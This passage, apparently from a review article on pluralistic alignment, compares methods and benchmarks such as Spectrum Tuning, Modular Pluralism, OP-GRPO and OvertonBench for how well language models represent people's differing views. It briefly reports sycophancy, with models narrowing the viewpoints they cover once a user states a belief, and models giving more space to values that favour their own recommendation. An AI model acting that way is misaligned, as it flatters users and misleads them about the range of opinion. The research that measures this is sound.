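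The finding is convincing as a correction to studies that treat every loss of variety between answers as a loss of content, but less convincing as evidence that nothing valuable disappeared. GPT-4 is itself a post-trained model, and if it tends to rate unusual opinions as unhelpful, the study would count their removal as quality control. No survey established which views people hold on these questions. "Both" means two sides of a yes-or-no question, which may leave out many reasonable answers. Other questions in the controversial set, such as whether there were dinosaurs on Noah's Ark, have only one reasonable answer. Testing coverage properly requires collecting people's own viewpoints, as OvertonBench later did.

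The result is compatible with the poll studies because they measure different behaviour. Someone who reads a long reply benefits from the extra views, while a program that uses a model to pick one option in each of ten thousand cases gets the narrow distribution.

### How the question is put

The result can also depend on how researchers obtain a model's answers. Wu and Bodhwani distinguish between reading the probability of each answer letter, sampling complete answers and counting them, and asking the model to estimate what percentage of people would give each answer. They say researchers should not treat these methods as interchangeable. A model could pass the third kind of test and fail the other two if it correctly estimated that 60% of people choose A but chose A itself every time.

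Sampling introduces a setting called temperature, which flattens or sharpens the model's probabilities, so the same model can measure as closer to the people or further from them. At a temperature of 1, the narrow model from the earlier example answers A 95% of the time, and its total variation distance from the people is 0.35. At 2, it answers A about 81% of the time, and the distance falls to 0.21. At 0.5, it almost always answers A, and the distance is 0.40.

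Reading the letters has a different weakness, because researchers discard every continuation that isn't one of the options and rescale the remaining probabilities. *Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) found that newer base models put only about half of their probability on valid answers when given a description of the task but no examples. Rescaling hides this, so a base model can appear to represent a population well even though about half of its output would be useless to anyone running a survey. Post-trained models rarely give invalid answers. Comparisons based on rescaled letters are therefore fair about which opinions a model favours, but they overstate how useful base models are as survey tools.

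None of this accounts for the narrowing, since each comparison in the roadmap's experiment used the same kind of test for base and post-trained models. Santurkar and colleagues also got the same results when they changed the prompt templates and reordered the options. But the distance of 0.51 depends on both the model and how it was questioned, so other methods won't necessarily produce the same number.

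### Spectrum Tuning

In October 2025, several of the roadmap's researchers released Spectrum Tuning, an attempt to supply the training method that the roadmap had found lacking. It applies the cross-entropy objective from pretraining to data in which many answers are valid.

Sorensen and colleagues created over 90 tasks from more than 40 data sources. Many contain one person's answers to a series of survey questions or their ratings of a series of items. Others contain poems in a given format or numbers drawn at random from a normal distribution.

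1. The program picks a task and writes out its description, followed by a series of examples in random order. In a survey task, each example is a question (the input) and one person's answer (the output).
2. In about a fifth of cases it leaves the description out, so that the model has to work out the task from the examples.
3. The model predicts each output from everything that comes before it. Only the outputs count towards the loss, so the model isn't trained to write descriptions or questions. Without a description, the first output doesn't count either, because nothing would indicate what it should be.
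4. The program adjusts the model to lower the cross-entropy and moves to the next task. It goes through the data only once, since repetition would encourage memorising.

Because the model sees the examples in sequence, the same loss trains it both to match a population and to adapt to an individual. When it predicts the first answer, it has no information about the person, so its best prediction is the distribution of answers among people in general. By the tenth, it has nine earlier answers from that person and should favour what they are likely to say.

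Sorensen and colleagues trained three base models of 8 to 14 billion parameters and tested them on seven datasets from sources absent from training. One dataset, about books in the New York Times, came from 2024 work on distributional alignment by Meister and colleagues. The table shows the results for the two tests the roadmap used. It gives the Jensen-Shannon divergence, while the roadmap gave its square root, so the numbers here look smaller.

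| Test | Model | Base | Post-trained by developer | Spectrum Tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GlobalOpinionQA | Gemma 3 12B | 0.094 | 0.270 | 0.077 |
| GlobalOpinionQA | Qwen3 14B | 0.088 | 0.274 | 0.090 |
| GlobalOpinionQA | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.108 | 0.163 | 0.091 |
| Personality | Gemma 3 12B | 0.126 | 0.347 | 0.083 |
| Personality | Qwen3 14B | 0.093 | 0.405 | 0.100 |
| Personality | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.087 | 0.131 | 0.063 |

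These results confirm the roadmap's hypothesis on newer models and more kinds of data. The developers' own post-training increased the divergence in 20 of 21 comparisons. The exception was Llama on a test of random draws from an urn, which does not measure opinion. On the personality questionnaire, where GPT-3's divergence had decreased, the divergence increased for all three models.

Spectrum Tuning matched people better than the base model did in 10 of the 21 comparisons, equally well in 10, and worse in one. To the researchers' knowledge, no earlier method had beaten base models at this on unfamiliar datasets. The gains over the base models are modest, and most of the benefit comes from avoiding the loss that ordinary post-training causes. The tuned models also put more than 90% of their probability on valid answers, which makes them far more usable than base models for simulating a survey.

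Sorensen and colleagues then tested variations of Spectrum Tuning. When only the last output in each series counted in training, the average divergence rose from 0.069 to 0.103. Training on tasks with a single correct answer gave 0.111, compared with 0.086 for an equally small amount of the diverse data, so both the data and the form of training contribute. Another variation started from the developers' post-trained models, whose average divergence was 0.228. Spectrum Tuning reduced it to 0.069, the same as when it started from base models, so further training can largely undo whatever effect ordinary post-training has on the spread of answers.

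Spectrum-tuned models make poor chatbots, however. They performed about as well as base models on general tests of ability but worse than the developers' post-trained versions, and they often ignored precise instructions, such as a request for a five-word answer. Sorensen and colleagues raise the possibility that giving the single best reply and matching a distribution are fundamentally in tension, in which case a developer might need separate models for the two jobs. The experiments do not settle this, and they included only models far smaller than the ones most people use.

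### Correct in total, wrong for each group

A more direct approach trains a model on the poll results themselves. In the running example, the model would learn from all the shares (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), whereas training on the majority answer would teach it only A. Wu and Bodhwani list several methods that optimise response distributions in this way. Kambhatla and colleagues presented *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* (2025) at a computational linguistics conference in 2026. Wu and Bodhwani include it among work that evaluates a model against the answers of subgroups, and cite it when they warn that a pooled average can hide failures on particular groups.

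In Wu and Bodhwani's earlier example, a model swapped the percentages of two groups choosing A, 80% and 20%, and still got the total exactly right. The total is an average of the groups, weighted by size, so an error in one can cancel an error in the other. The errors cancelled completely only because the groups were the same size. If the group that favours A made up 70% of the population, 62% of people would choose A overall, but the model would predict 38%. That error of 24 percentage points is still much smaller than the 60-point error within each group.

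The example is hypothetical, and no model in these studies reversed two groups so neatly, but it shows a limit of the national comparisons. GlobalOpinionQA averages everyone within a country, as Durmus and colleagues acknowledge. A model that Spectrum Tuning or survey data has brought closer to the American average could still misrepresent older or more religious Americans, whom every model in the OpinionQA study represented poorly. Similarly, Wu and Bodhwani note that a model may come close to each country's answers and still flatten or exaggerate the differences between countries.

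Checking each group separately takes more data than most surveys have. If a poll includes 50 people from a group and 60% of them choose A, the standard error is about 7 percentage points. Even a model that matched the group's true opinion exactly would typically appear off by 5 or 6 points.

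## Modular Pluralism and the systems tested against it

Four months after the roadmap, three of the people who wrote it helped build one system for all three forms of pluralism. *Modular Pluralism* (Feng, Sorensen and colleagues, 2024) paired a chatbot with a pool of smaller models, each trained on the writing of one community. The researchers did not retrain the chatbot itself, because outsiders cannot retrain the most popular commercial models, and retraining a model every time somebody notices a neglected community would be very expensive.

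Modular Pluralism pairs a chatbot, called the main model, with a pool of six community models. Each community model is a copy of Mistral-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, trained on news or social media from the left, centre or right of American politics. When a user asks a question, the community models write comments on it, and the main model uses the comments in one of three ways.

1. For an Overton answer, the main model receives all six comments along with the question and summarises them in a single reply.
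2. For a steerable answer, the main model receives an attribute, such as a political party, picks the comment that best reflects it, and bases its reply on that comment.
3. For a distributional answer, the main model answers the question six times, each time after reading a different comment. The program records the probability of each option and averages the six sets of probabilities.

Feng and colleagues estimate that six community models add only about 10% to the computation required by a main model with 405 billion parameters. But most of their own experiments used much smaller main models. The community models together are more than three times the size of a main model with 13 billion parameters.

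### Six tests

Feng and colleagues compared Modular Pluralism with three simpler methods: the main model alone, the main model with an instruction to reflect diverse values and perspectives, and a version that consults only the most suitable community model. They used six main models, in both base and post-trained versions. The table shows gains over the best of the three methods.

| Form | What the test asks | Result with Modular Pluralism |
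|---|---|---|
| Overton | How many of ValuePrism's values for a situation does the answer cover? | 27.8% more with Llama 2 13B, 50.3% more with ChatGPT |
| Overton | Which of two answers is more pluralistic? | Win rate 45.8% higher with human judges, 16.5% higher with GPT-4 |
| Steerable | Does a given value support an act, oppose it, or could it do either? | ChatGPT's accuracy rose from 65.9% to 73.0% |
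| Steerable | What is an American group's most common answer to a poll question? | ChatGPT's accuracy rose from 53.1% to 56.4% |
| Distributional | Is the model certain on clear moral dilemmas and evenly split on ambiguous ones? | Average mismatch fell by 16.1% |
| Distributional | How do people in a given country answer a poll question? | ChatGPT's Jensen-Shannon distance fell from 0.390 to 0.316 |

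Even with the community models, Llama 2 13B covered only 29% of the listed values, up from 17% by itself. Coverage rose from 19% to 36% with the 70-billion-parameter version but fell from 17% to 15% with the 7-billion-parameter version. The drop may have occurred because a weak main model cannot summarise six comments well.

Some of the steering gains are also less impressive than they look. Llama 2 13B's accuracy on the three-way value question rose from 21% to 52%, but random guessing would score about 33%. The model alone evidently could not handle the task, so ChatGPT's smaller gain is a better guide to how much the method helps. The moral dilemmas test has a different weakness. It assumes that a 50–50 split is correct for every ambiguous dilemma, whether or not people divide evenly.

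The national polls come closest to testing whether the system represents real populations. The improvement was largest for the United States (25.8%) and smallest for Nigeria (9.3%), as one would expect from a pool trained on American news and Reddit. Feng and colleagues reduced the distance by a further 5.2% for Japan and India when they added a model trained on descriptions of Asian culture, and by 6.7% for Nigeria and Kenya when they instead added one for African culture. These gains are small, but they came without retraining anything already in the system, which is the main attraction of a modular design.

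### How much each community counts

In the distributional mode, somebody has to decide how much weight each community gets. If dᵢ is the set of answer probabilities that the main model gives after reading community i's comment, the final probabilities are

d = w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + wₖdₖ

where the weights w are at least zero and add up to 1.

Suppose the pool has three community models, and the question is whether schools should ban smartphones. The main model gives a ban 80% after reading the left's comment, 50% after the centre's and 20% after the right's. Equal weights produce 50%. Someone then replaces the left's model with two, one trained on left-leaning news and one on left-leaning Reddit posts, and both lead the main model to 80%. Equal weights now give

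(0.8 + 0.8 + 0.5 + 0.2) / 4 = 0.575

The left's share of the total has gone from a third to a half, although nobody has changed their mind about smartphones. It now counts for twice as much as the centre or the right because of how an engineer divided up the training data.

Weighting by population solves this if the shares are known. If the left makes up a third of the population, its two models get a sixth each, and the result returns to 50%. Feng and colleagues suggest using figures such as the shares of registered Democrats, Republicans and independents. Estimating what share of Americans centre-leaning Reddit represents is harder. Wu and Bodhwani point out that the formula describes a population only if its groups don't overlap and together include everyone. A person who reads conservative news and posts on Reddit belongs to two of the communities, so adding up the groups would count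 that person twice.

Even with correct shares, the answer could still be wrong, because dᵢ is the main model's answer distribution after reading one comment, not a poll of community i. If a post-trained main model becomes almost certain after reading each comment, the mixture amounts to a vote among six comments and loses the disagreement within each community.

The weights cannot make up for a community that has no model in the pool either. In the example, every possible average lies between 20% and 80%. Suppose that the three modelled communities, in equal numbers, make up 60% of the population, and that a fourth community with no model makes up the other 40%. If 95% of the fourth community want a ban, the true total is

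0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.95 = 0.68

Fixed weights can't reliably make up for the missing community, because the pool contains no information about its views. An engineer could reproduce 68% by giving the left a weight of 0.6, the centre 0.4 and the right zero. But if the three models give the same probabilities on the next question and only 5% of the missing community say yes, the true total is 32%, while the system still answers 68%.

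The other two modes have the same gap. The main model can select only comments that the community models wrote. In a summary it can add its own points, and on average a third of the sentences in its replies didn't come from any of the comments. But those additions reflect the main model's range of views, which the community models were supposed to broaden.

### Healthcare

*VITAL* (Shetty, Beheshti and colleagues, 2025) tested the system on health questions, where religion, culture and personal values often conflict. The researchers built their benchmark from existing opinion polls, collections of moral dilemmas and ValuePrism. They used a language model, FLAN-T5, to remove items that were unrelated to health, did not divide opinion or required no action. Human annotators then checked a tenth of the remaining items and judged 80% of that sample to be health-related. They rejected "Spanking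 my children", for example, which the researchers thought was arguably about health.

| Form | Situations in text | Multiple-choice questions |
|---|---|---|
| Overton | 1,649 | none |
| Steerable | 11,952 | 3,388 |
| Distributional | none | 1,857 |

Many of the benchmark's 13,601 "value-laden situations" appear to be repeats. The 1,649 Overton situations come with an average of 7.24 values each, which makes about 11,940 situation-value pairs, so the steerable items seem to be largely these pairs.

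Modular Pluralism generally did worse than simpler methods on VITAL. For all eight main models, instructing the post-trained model to be pluralistic produced better coverage than using the six community models. With ChatGPT, coverage was 32% with the instruction and 18% with Modular Pluralism. Seven of the eight also had better coverage on their own than with Modular Pluralism. The simpler methods did better at steering too. Modular Pluralism was more competitive at matching distributions, where it sometimes came first, although base models without any additions generally did best.

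Part of the difference in coverage comes from the way researchers measure it. A program checks each sentence of an answer separately to see whether it implies one of the listed values, so an answer with more sentences has more chances to score. Llama 2 13B wrote about 15 sentences when given only the instruction and about 7 when summarising comments. Shetty and colleagues noticed that summaries often packed several arguments into one sentence, which the program tends to miss. But length can't explain the whole difference, because Modular Pluralism also did not clearly win when people and GPT-4 compared 100 pairs of answers for each method.

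The community models' comments together covered 48% of the values in VITAL, but the final answers covered only 15% to 25%. Some of that drop is the length effect again, since six comments contain more sentences than one summary. The rest suggests that the main model discards much of what it is given. Feng and colleagues had found something similar in their own tests, where only about half of the comments were reflected at all in the final reply.

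Shetty and colleagues also replaced the community models with copies of the original Mistral model, which had no community training, and told each copy to play a health-related role. Six roles covered 44% of the values and ten covered 49%. Training on community text therefore added about four percentage points over assigning roles to the same model.

### Invented stakeholders

*Pluralistic Alignment for Healthcare* (Zhong, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) introduces EthosAgents, a system based on this finding. For each situation, the language model DeepSeek-R1 generates six personas, each with a name, a core value, an ethical framework, a right or duty, an emotion and a stakeholder role. One is a "Public Health Steward", a utilitarian who values collective wellbeing and represents public health systems. A smaller model writes a comment in the voice of each persona, and the main model uses the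 comments as it would in Modular Pluralism.

The table gives coverage on VITAL for the seven post-trained models that both healthcare papers tested, in per cent.

| Main model | Alone | With an instruction | Modular Pluralism | EthosAgents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 20.8 | 22.9 | 15.4 | 23.1 |
| Llama 2 13B | 19.4 | 33.0 | 14.8 | 22.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 18.9 | 27.4 | 24.5 | 25.4 |
| Gemma 7B | 38.6 | 40.6 | 22.2 | 30.2 |
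| Qwen2.5 7B | 32.4 | 34.4 | 22.3 | 44.3 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 31.3 | 29.4 | 25.1 | 42.7 |
| ChatGPT | 26.7 | 32.2 | 18.1 | 21.1 |

EthosAgents beat Modular Pluralism with every main model. But Zhong and colleagues left the plain instruction out of their comparison, and it did better than EthosAgents with four of the seven models. They also report two figures for EthosAgents with Qwen2.5 14B, 42.7% and 25.5%, in what appears to be the same set-up. If the lower figure is correct, EthosAgents did worse than Qwen2.5 14B alone.

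The personas produced the highest steering accuracy for almost every main model and came closest to the target distributions for all seven. They also outscored Modular Pluralism on its original tests, for example by 30% to 22% on coverage with Llama 2 13B. Feng and colleagues had reported 29% for Modular Pluralism with that model, so most of this margin depends on the lower score in the rerun.

With Qwen2.5 7B as the main model, a single persona raised coverage from 32% to 38%, three raised it to 44%, and going from three to six added less than a point. A good part of the benefit therefore comes from having any extra comment to work with, rather than several opposed ones.

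A system can easily invent new personas for each question, which makes them useful for an Overton answer. But they make the weighting problem worse, because an invented persona such as "Public Health Steward" has no known share of the population, while registered Republicans have a known share of the electorate. Wu and Bodhwani therefore don't accept an invented perspective as an estimate of what a population thinks.

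### Training one small model instead

All these systems run several models to produce one answer. In *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, Yu Fu, Seongho Son and Ilija Bogunovic instead train a single small model to write Overton answers, using OP-GRPO, a method from February 2026.

Fu and colleagues took their training data from ValuePrism, whose lists often repeat one idea as a value, a right and a duty. They removed the repetitions. Where fewer than five perspectives remained, they had a language model write new ones, which people then reviewed. The share of situations without repetition rose from 48% to 91%. Training then takes three steps.

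1. The model imitates 16,000 sample answers from a larger model. Each answer lists its perspectives one by one and then summarises them in ordinary prose.
2. For each of 12,000 situations, the model writes a group of answers. A second program compares the perspectives in each answer with the reference list and pairs them off, so that one sentence can't claim credit for two references.
3. A reinforcement learning algorithm makes answers that score above their group's average more likely, and those below it less likely.

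The score has three parts: up to 1.5 points for covering the reference list, up to 0.3 for having distinct perspectives, and up to 0.2 for following the format. Suppose the list has eight perspectives. One answer gives six, of which five match the list and one repeats another. It earns 1.2 points for covering 5/8 of the list and 0.2 because 5/6 of its perspectives are distinct. A second answer gives six distinct perspectives, of which four match the list, and earns 0.9 for coverage and 0.3 for distinctness. Before format points are added, the first answer scores higher, 1.4 to 1.2, because coverage is worth the most points.

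The small reward for distinctness is still necessary because, without it, the model produced longer and longer answers during training to raise its coverage. The reward stabilized answer length without reducing coverage.

Fu and colleagues tested the trained models on 2,000 situations from the same cleaned data. Their main score is the average probability, as estimated by an entailment program, that an answer expresses each reference perspective. The trained Qwen2.5-3B, which has 3 billion parameters, scored 46.7. Modular Pluralism, which used a 14-billion-parameter model to write its summaries, scored 39.2. The trained model's summaries were less than half as long, so its higher score was not due to writing more.

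When the comparison was repeated with a second entailment program, the trained 3B model scored clearly higher on situations with five reference perspectives (43.1 to 31.4) but slightly lower on those with ten (25.8 to 26.0). With a third, it scored higher on both. GPT-5.4 also rated its answers higher, at 4.54 out of 5 against 4.40, but for helpfulness, clarity, factual accuracy, depth and engagement rather than pluralism.

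### Practising on the test's own list

The reference list stays the same when the evaluator changes. Fu and colleagues call its entries "human reference perspectives", but most of them come from GPT-4's lists in ValuePrism. OP-GRPO trains a model to reproduce such lists, whereas Modular Pluralism's community models learned from news and Reddit. The result shows that the training works and that one small model can do a job that previously took seven. But a view that GPT-4 never listed earns no credit in training or testing, so the result cannot show that the small model's perspectives are closer to those people hold.

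ValuePrism also supplies the values for the Modular Pluralism and VITAL coverage tests. *VISPA* (2026) evaluates a later system on both tests with the same entailment program. These results therefore have the same limit.

Fu and colleagues ran one test that starts from people's opinions. They used OvertonBench, which groups real respondents by viewpoint, and had another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, judge how well each answer represented them. They changed the judge's instructions to let an answer score well if it included one clear perspective that matched the respondent's, even among several others. The table compares the two tests.

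| System | Score on ValuePrism-based test | Share of viewpoint groups covered, adjusted OvertonBench |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, told to give several perspectives | 39.2 | 0.441 |
| Qwen3-8B with OP-GRPO | 47.2 | 0.428 |
| Llama 3.2 3B with OP-GRPO | 45.6 | 0.424 |
| Modular Pluralism | 39.2 | 0.389 |
| Qwen2.5-3B with OP-GRPO | 46.7 | 0.359 |

The advantage that models trained with OP-GRPO had over other systems on the first test shrank or vanished on the second, where the reference perspectives came from people. The trained 3B Qwen model, which had beaten Modular Pluralism by 7.5 points, fell behind it, and GPT-5.4 went from a tie with Modular Pluralism to first place. Some of the benefit of training did carry over, since each trained model covered more groups than the same model given only an instruction (0.359 against 0.326 for Qwen2.5-3B).

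## OvertonBench: measuring how many viewpoints an answer covers

Tests built on ValuePrism compare an answer with a list that GPT-4 wrote. Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, instead asked people whether an answer represented them. Their benchmark, OvertonBench, estimates how much a single reply covers of the roadmap's window, the set of reasonable answers to a question. They released the first version in December 2025 and presented a revised one at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026.

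Fifteen of the 60 questions are political and come from Model Slant, a 2025 study of perceived political bias in chatbots. The other 45 come from PRISM, a dataset of questions that people from many countries asked language models. These 45 questions deal with religion, family, work and personal values, and include "Are soulmates real?" The revised study tested eight models and recruited 1,208 Americans, chosen to resemble the US population in age, gender, ethnicity and party.

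1. Each participant received three of the questions at random and wrote a short statement of their own view on each.
2. The participant read all eight models' answers and rated how far each one represented their perspective, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (fully).
3. The participant voted "agree", "disagree" or "neutral" on at least ten statements that other people had written about the same question.
4. A program sorted the people who had answered a question into groups with similar votes. It adapts a method from Polis, an online platform for public consultations, and chooses the number of groups itself.
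5. A group counts as represented if its members gave the answer an average rating of at least 4. A model's score on the question is the share of groups it represents, and its OvertonScore is the average over all questions.

The procedure produced 28,992 ratings, from about 60 people per question.

Suppose 60 people answer the question about banning smartphones in schools, and their votes put them in five groups:

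| Group's view | People | Average rating of the answer | Represented? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban for the whole school day | 30 | 3.8 | No |
| Ban during lessons only | 14 | 4.3 | Yes |
| No ban | 9 | 2.1 | No |
| Let each school decide | 5 | 4.0 | Yes |
| Ban for younger pupils only | 2 | 3.0 | No |

The answer represents two of the five groups, so it scores 0.4. Poole-Dayan and colleagues also report a score that weights each group by its size, which here is 19/60, or 0.32. The largest group's rating, from 30 people, was 0.2 points below the threshold. If it had reached the threshold, the answer would have scored 0.6, or 0.82 when weighted.

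The paper's formal definition differs slightly from what the program computes. Under the definition, an answer covers a viewpoint if most of the people who hold it feel represented, but the program uses their average rating. If five people give ratings of 5, 5, 4, 1 and 1, most of them feel represented, but the average is 3.2, which is too low for the program to count the viewpoint as covered.

### How to read a score of 0.4

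The eight models' scores, adjusted for question difficulty, ranged from 0.35 to 0.42 (0.35 to 0.41 in the paper's summary). These scores are low against a maximum of 1, but they depend heavily on how finely the program divides people.

*Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* gives an example about limits on carbon emissions, with groups of 49, 3 and 8 people. OpenAI's o4-mini argued for strict rules, which represented only the group of 49. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick recommended balancing limits with economic growth, which represented only the group of 3. Each answer scores 0.33 because it covers one of the three groups, but weighting by group size gives o4-mini 0.82 and Llama 4 Maverick 0.05. In the full results, the same question has four groups, and the published shares imply that the fourth had one member.

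For some of the political questions, many groups contain only one person. On conversion therapy for gay people, the program found 13 groups, and the shares imply that at least 11 of them had one member. The groups that each model represented contained 82% to 87% of the participants, but the models' scores ranged from 0.15 to 0.38. On diversity programmes, Claude 3.7 Sonnet got a quarter of the available score because one person felt represented.

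One person's votes and ratings are weak evidence that a separate viewpoint exists or that an answer covers it, even though a lone dissenter may well hold a reasonable view and the roadmap's definition gives every view in the window equal weight.

The weighted scores largely avoid this problem, but they still average only 0.48. An answer that represented only the largest group on every question would get a weighted score of 0.524, and DeepSeek V3, at 0.530, was the only model to beat that. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that ratings within large groups are noisier, since people who share a view can still disagree about whether an answer expresses it. If a group counts as represented when any of the eight models satisfied it, the score is 0.69, or 0.77 when weighted. So the models left many people feeling unrepresented, but very small groups account for a good part of the gap between 0.4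 and 1.

To check the grouping, Poole-Dayan and colleagues compared how people voted on statements from inside and outside their own group. People approved of 85% of the statements from their own group and disapproved of 6%. For statements from other groups, they approved of 49% and disapproved of 38%. The difference is large, but some difference was inevitable because the program had formed the groups from those same votes.

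### Which model came first

The table gives the adjusted scores for all the questions and for each of the two sources.

| Model | All 60 questions | 15 political questions | 45 everyday questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.417 | 0.219 | 0.492 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.404 | 0.309 | 0.433 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.397 | 0.289 | 0.433 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.397 | 0.268 | 0.442 |
| o4-mini | 0.393 | 0.358 | 0.395 |
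| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.387 | 0.226 | 0.445 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.384 | 0.261 | 0.427 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.350 | 0.282 | 0.367 |

DeepSeek V3's overall lead is within the margin of error. Only Gemma, in last place, differs from the average by more than chance would easily explain.

In an earlier pilot, Poole-Dayan and colleagues asked 100 people about 30 political questions, using the same eight models, and o4-mini came first. It lost first place in the main study because that study added 45 questions about everyday life, on which o4-mini came seventh. The pilot was small, with about ten people per question, but that doesn't explain the change, since o4-mini still leads on the 15 political questions that the main study kept, with a score significantly above average. DeepSeek V3 came last on the political questions and first on the others.

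The overall ranking therefore depends on the mix of questions, and nobody has a principled reason for including three everyday questions for every political one. If the two sets counted equally, o4-mini would lead with 0.38 and DeepSeek V3 would fall to the middle of the table with 0.36. The political scores are more useful to a developer choosing a model for a news site, and the everyday scores to one choosing a model for a family advice service. Gemma stood out as weak in the pilot but came fourth on the political questions in the main study, a discrepancy that the size of the pilot may explain.

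The threshold of 4 affects the models' order less. Poole-Dayan and colleagues repeated the analysis with thresholds from 3.6 to 3.9, and the top three models stayed the same on the full set of questions. Typically, about five of the 28 pairs of models switched order. They call the rankings highly robust, which is fair for the top three but overstated for the models in the middle, whose scores are nearly equal.

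### Pluralism and neutrality

The political questions allow a comparison with Model Slant, in which Americans compared pairs of answers and judged which way each leaned. Across the seven models in both studies, those with higher OvertonScores tended to seem more slanted, all of them towards the Democrats (correlation −0.41). Poole-Dayan and colleagues explain that a model can seem neutral by giving a generic centrist answer that leaves out minority views, while one that presents several views may strike people as biased.

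That is possible, but seven models are too few to establish it. Seven pairs of unrelated numbers would show a correlation at least this strong, in either direction, about 36% of the time. The carbon example also suggests another explanation. In it, o4-mini argued for one side and got a high weighted score because most participants were on that side, so an answer can seem slanted and represent many people without presenting several views. *Coordinates of Capability* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, 2026) cites the correlation as proof that pluralism is more than safe, centrist output. That conclusion is sensible, because an answer that takes the middle position omits the others, but it follows from the definitions, and the correlation adds little support.

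### A language model as the judge

Surveying a thousand people for every new model would be slow and expensive, so Poole-Dayan and colleagues tested whether a language model could predict the ratings. They gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a participant's written statement and that person's ratings of other models' answers to the same question, and asked it to predict the missing rating. Its predictions were off by 0.66 points on average. Predicting the average of the participant's ratings of the other seven answers was off by 0.70, so access to the texts improved accuracy only a little.

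The paper's headline figure for the judge is a rank correlation of 0.88 with the human results, where 1 means an identical order. Poole-Dayan and colleagues replaced people's ratings of one model at a time with predicted ones, recalculated the scores and compared the new order with the old. But the other seven models keep their human ratings, so most of the order can't change. Placing the eighth model at random would give an average correlation of 0.84.

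A harder test ranks all eight models by the judge's scores alone. Based on the paper's figures, this ranking has a correlation of about 0.26 with the human ranking. Claude 3.7 Sonnet moves from seventh place to first because the judge overestimated its score by 0.10. The error for the other seven models was at most 0.07, which is still half the gap between the best and worst human scores on these questions.

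The judge could probably detect a model that was far better or far worse than these eight. Poole-Dayan and colleagues recommend using the judge to narrow down many versions of a model, then having people rate the finalists. It was moderately good at this. Its top four models included three of the top four by human ratings, and its top two included one of the top two. The judge also works only on questions for which people have already rated some answers, so each new question needs a new survey.

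Scores for newer models are scarce. On the political questions, the judge gave Grok 4 a score of 0.348, GPT-5.1 0.327 and Gemini 3 Pro 0.188, the lowest of any model. The first two scores are too close to o4-mini's 0.362 in the same analysis for the judge to distinguish the models. In June 2026 the benchmark's website still listed only the original eight models, all from 2025 or earlier. The scores in *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, the paper that introduced OP-GRPO, aren't directly comparable with these because they come from a different judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash.

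### Coverage and validity

An OvertonScore measures coverage but not its counterpart, validity. Written as fractions, the two are:

coverage = supported viewpoints in the answer / all viewpoints people hold

validity = supported viewpoints in the answer / all viewpoints in the answer

The two fractions share a numerator, but only the denominator of validity grows as the answer gets longer. Adding a viewpoint that people hold raises coverage and cannot lower validity. Adding one that nobody holds lowers validity and leaves coverage unchanged. A writer who starts with the obvious positions and then keeps going will hit fewer and fewer real ones, so the two measures drift apart. Suppose people hold five views on a question:

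| Viewpoints in the answer | Of these, views people hold | Coverage | Validity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0.4 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.6 | 0.75 |
| 8 | 4 | 0.8 | 0.50 |
| 15 | 5 | 1.0 | 0.33 |

Training a model on coverage alone would produce something like the last row. OvertonBench does not directly penalize this, although readers might rate an answer lower if it buries their view among fourteen others.

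Validity is also harder to measure, because a real viewpoint missing from the reference set looks like one the model invented. With about 60 people per question, a view that 1% of the population holds has a 55% chance of not appearing. A low validity score could mean that the model made things up or that the researchers asked too few people.

Neither measure reflects how much space each view gets. In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, models' explanations usually mentioned the values on both sides but scored only 0.61 for giving the two sides equal emphasis. Models tended to write more about the values that favoured their own recommendation. *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) raises another objection, that studies of Overton pluralism report how much a model covers without discussing which topics it leaves out. Two models can both score 0.4 while leaving out the views of entirely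 different people.

### Viewpoints from Reddit threads

Coverage is always relative to some set of viewpoints, and Wu and Bodhwani point out that a benchmark can include only the viewpoints its collection method can find. OvertonBench leaves out everyone outside the United States and anyone who doesn't take online surveys in English. Other researchers have looked for viewpoints in what people had already written.

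*Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* (Mundada, Surana and colleagues, 2026) takes its viewpoints from Reddit. Its dataset, WildSCOPE, contains about 1,200 threads on economics, politics and personal conflicts. Its method, PLURALEVAL, uses a language model to split the comments into single opinions, groups the opinions that mean the same thing, and summarizes each group. A language model then judges which summaries an answer expresses. PLURALEVAL reports coverage as recall and validity as precision.

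Their main finding concerns sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with the user. When a prompt revealed what the user believed, the models covered fewer of the viewpoints in the thread. They were also worse at identifying which opinions were popular. In one check on personal conflicts, GPT-4.1 picked the opinion with more upvotes 77.4% of the time after a neutral prompt and 71.2% after one that stated a belief. OvertonBench would miss this effect because it uses neutral questions, whereas people who ask for advice often say what they think first.

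One peer reviewer objected that nobody had shown that people find higher-scoring answers more pluralistic. Mundada and colleagues replied that a person could judge this only if they knew every viewpoint in the thread, which is hard to arrange. OvertonBench avoids this problem because each person answers only about their own view. Another reviewer pointed out that one experiment measured coverage across several answers to the same prompt, whereas a user normally reads only one.

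After the reviewers also asked about the judge, Mundada and colleagues had two people check 100 of its decisions, and it agreed with them on 80. Most of its errors were lenient, accepting an opinion on the same topic that made a subtly different point. Mundada and colleagues argue that this doesn't affect comparisons between models because the judge is lenient towards all of them. That holds only if every model benefits equally, and a model that writes vaguely may benefit more than one that takes clear positions.

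Reddit users are disproportionately male and, as a reviewer noted, also differ from the wider population in ideology. A thread contains only the opinions people chose to post, so a common view may be missing because it seemed too obvious or because its holders expected abuse. An answer that includes a view missing from the thread would score lower on precision.

### Viewpoints from debates and databases

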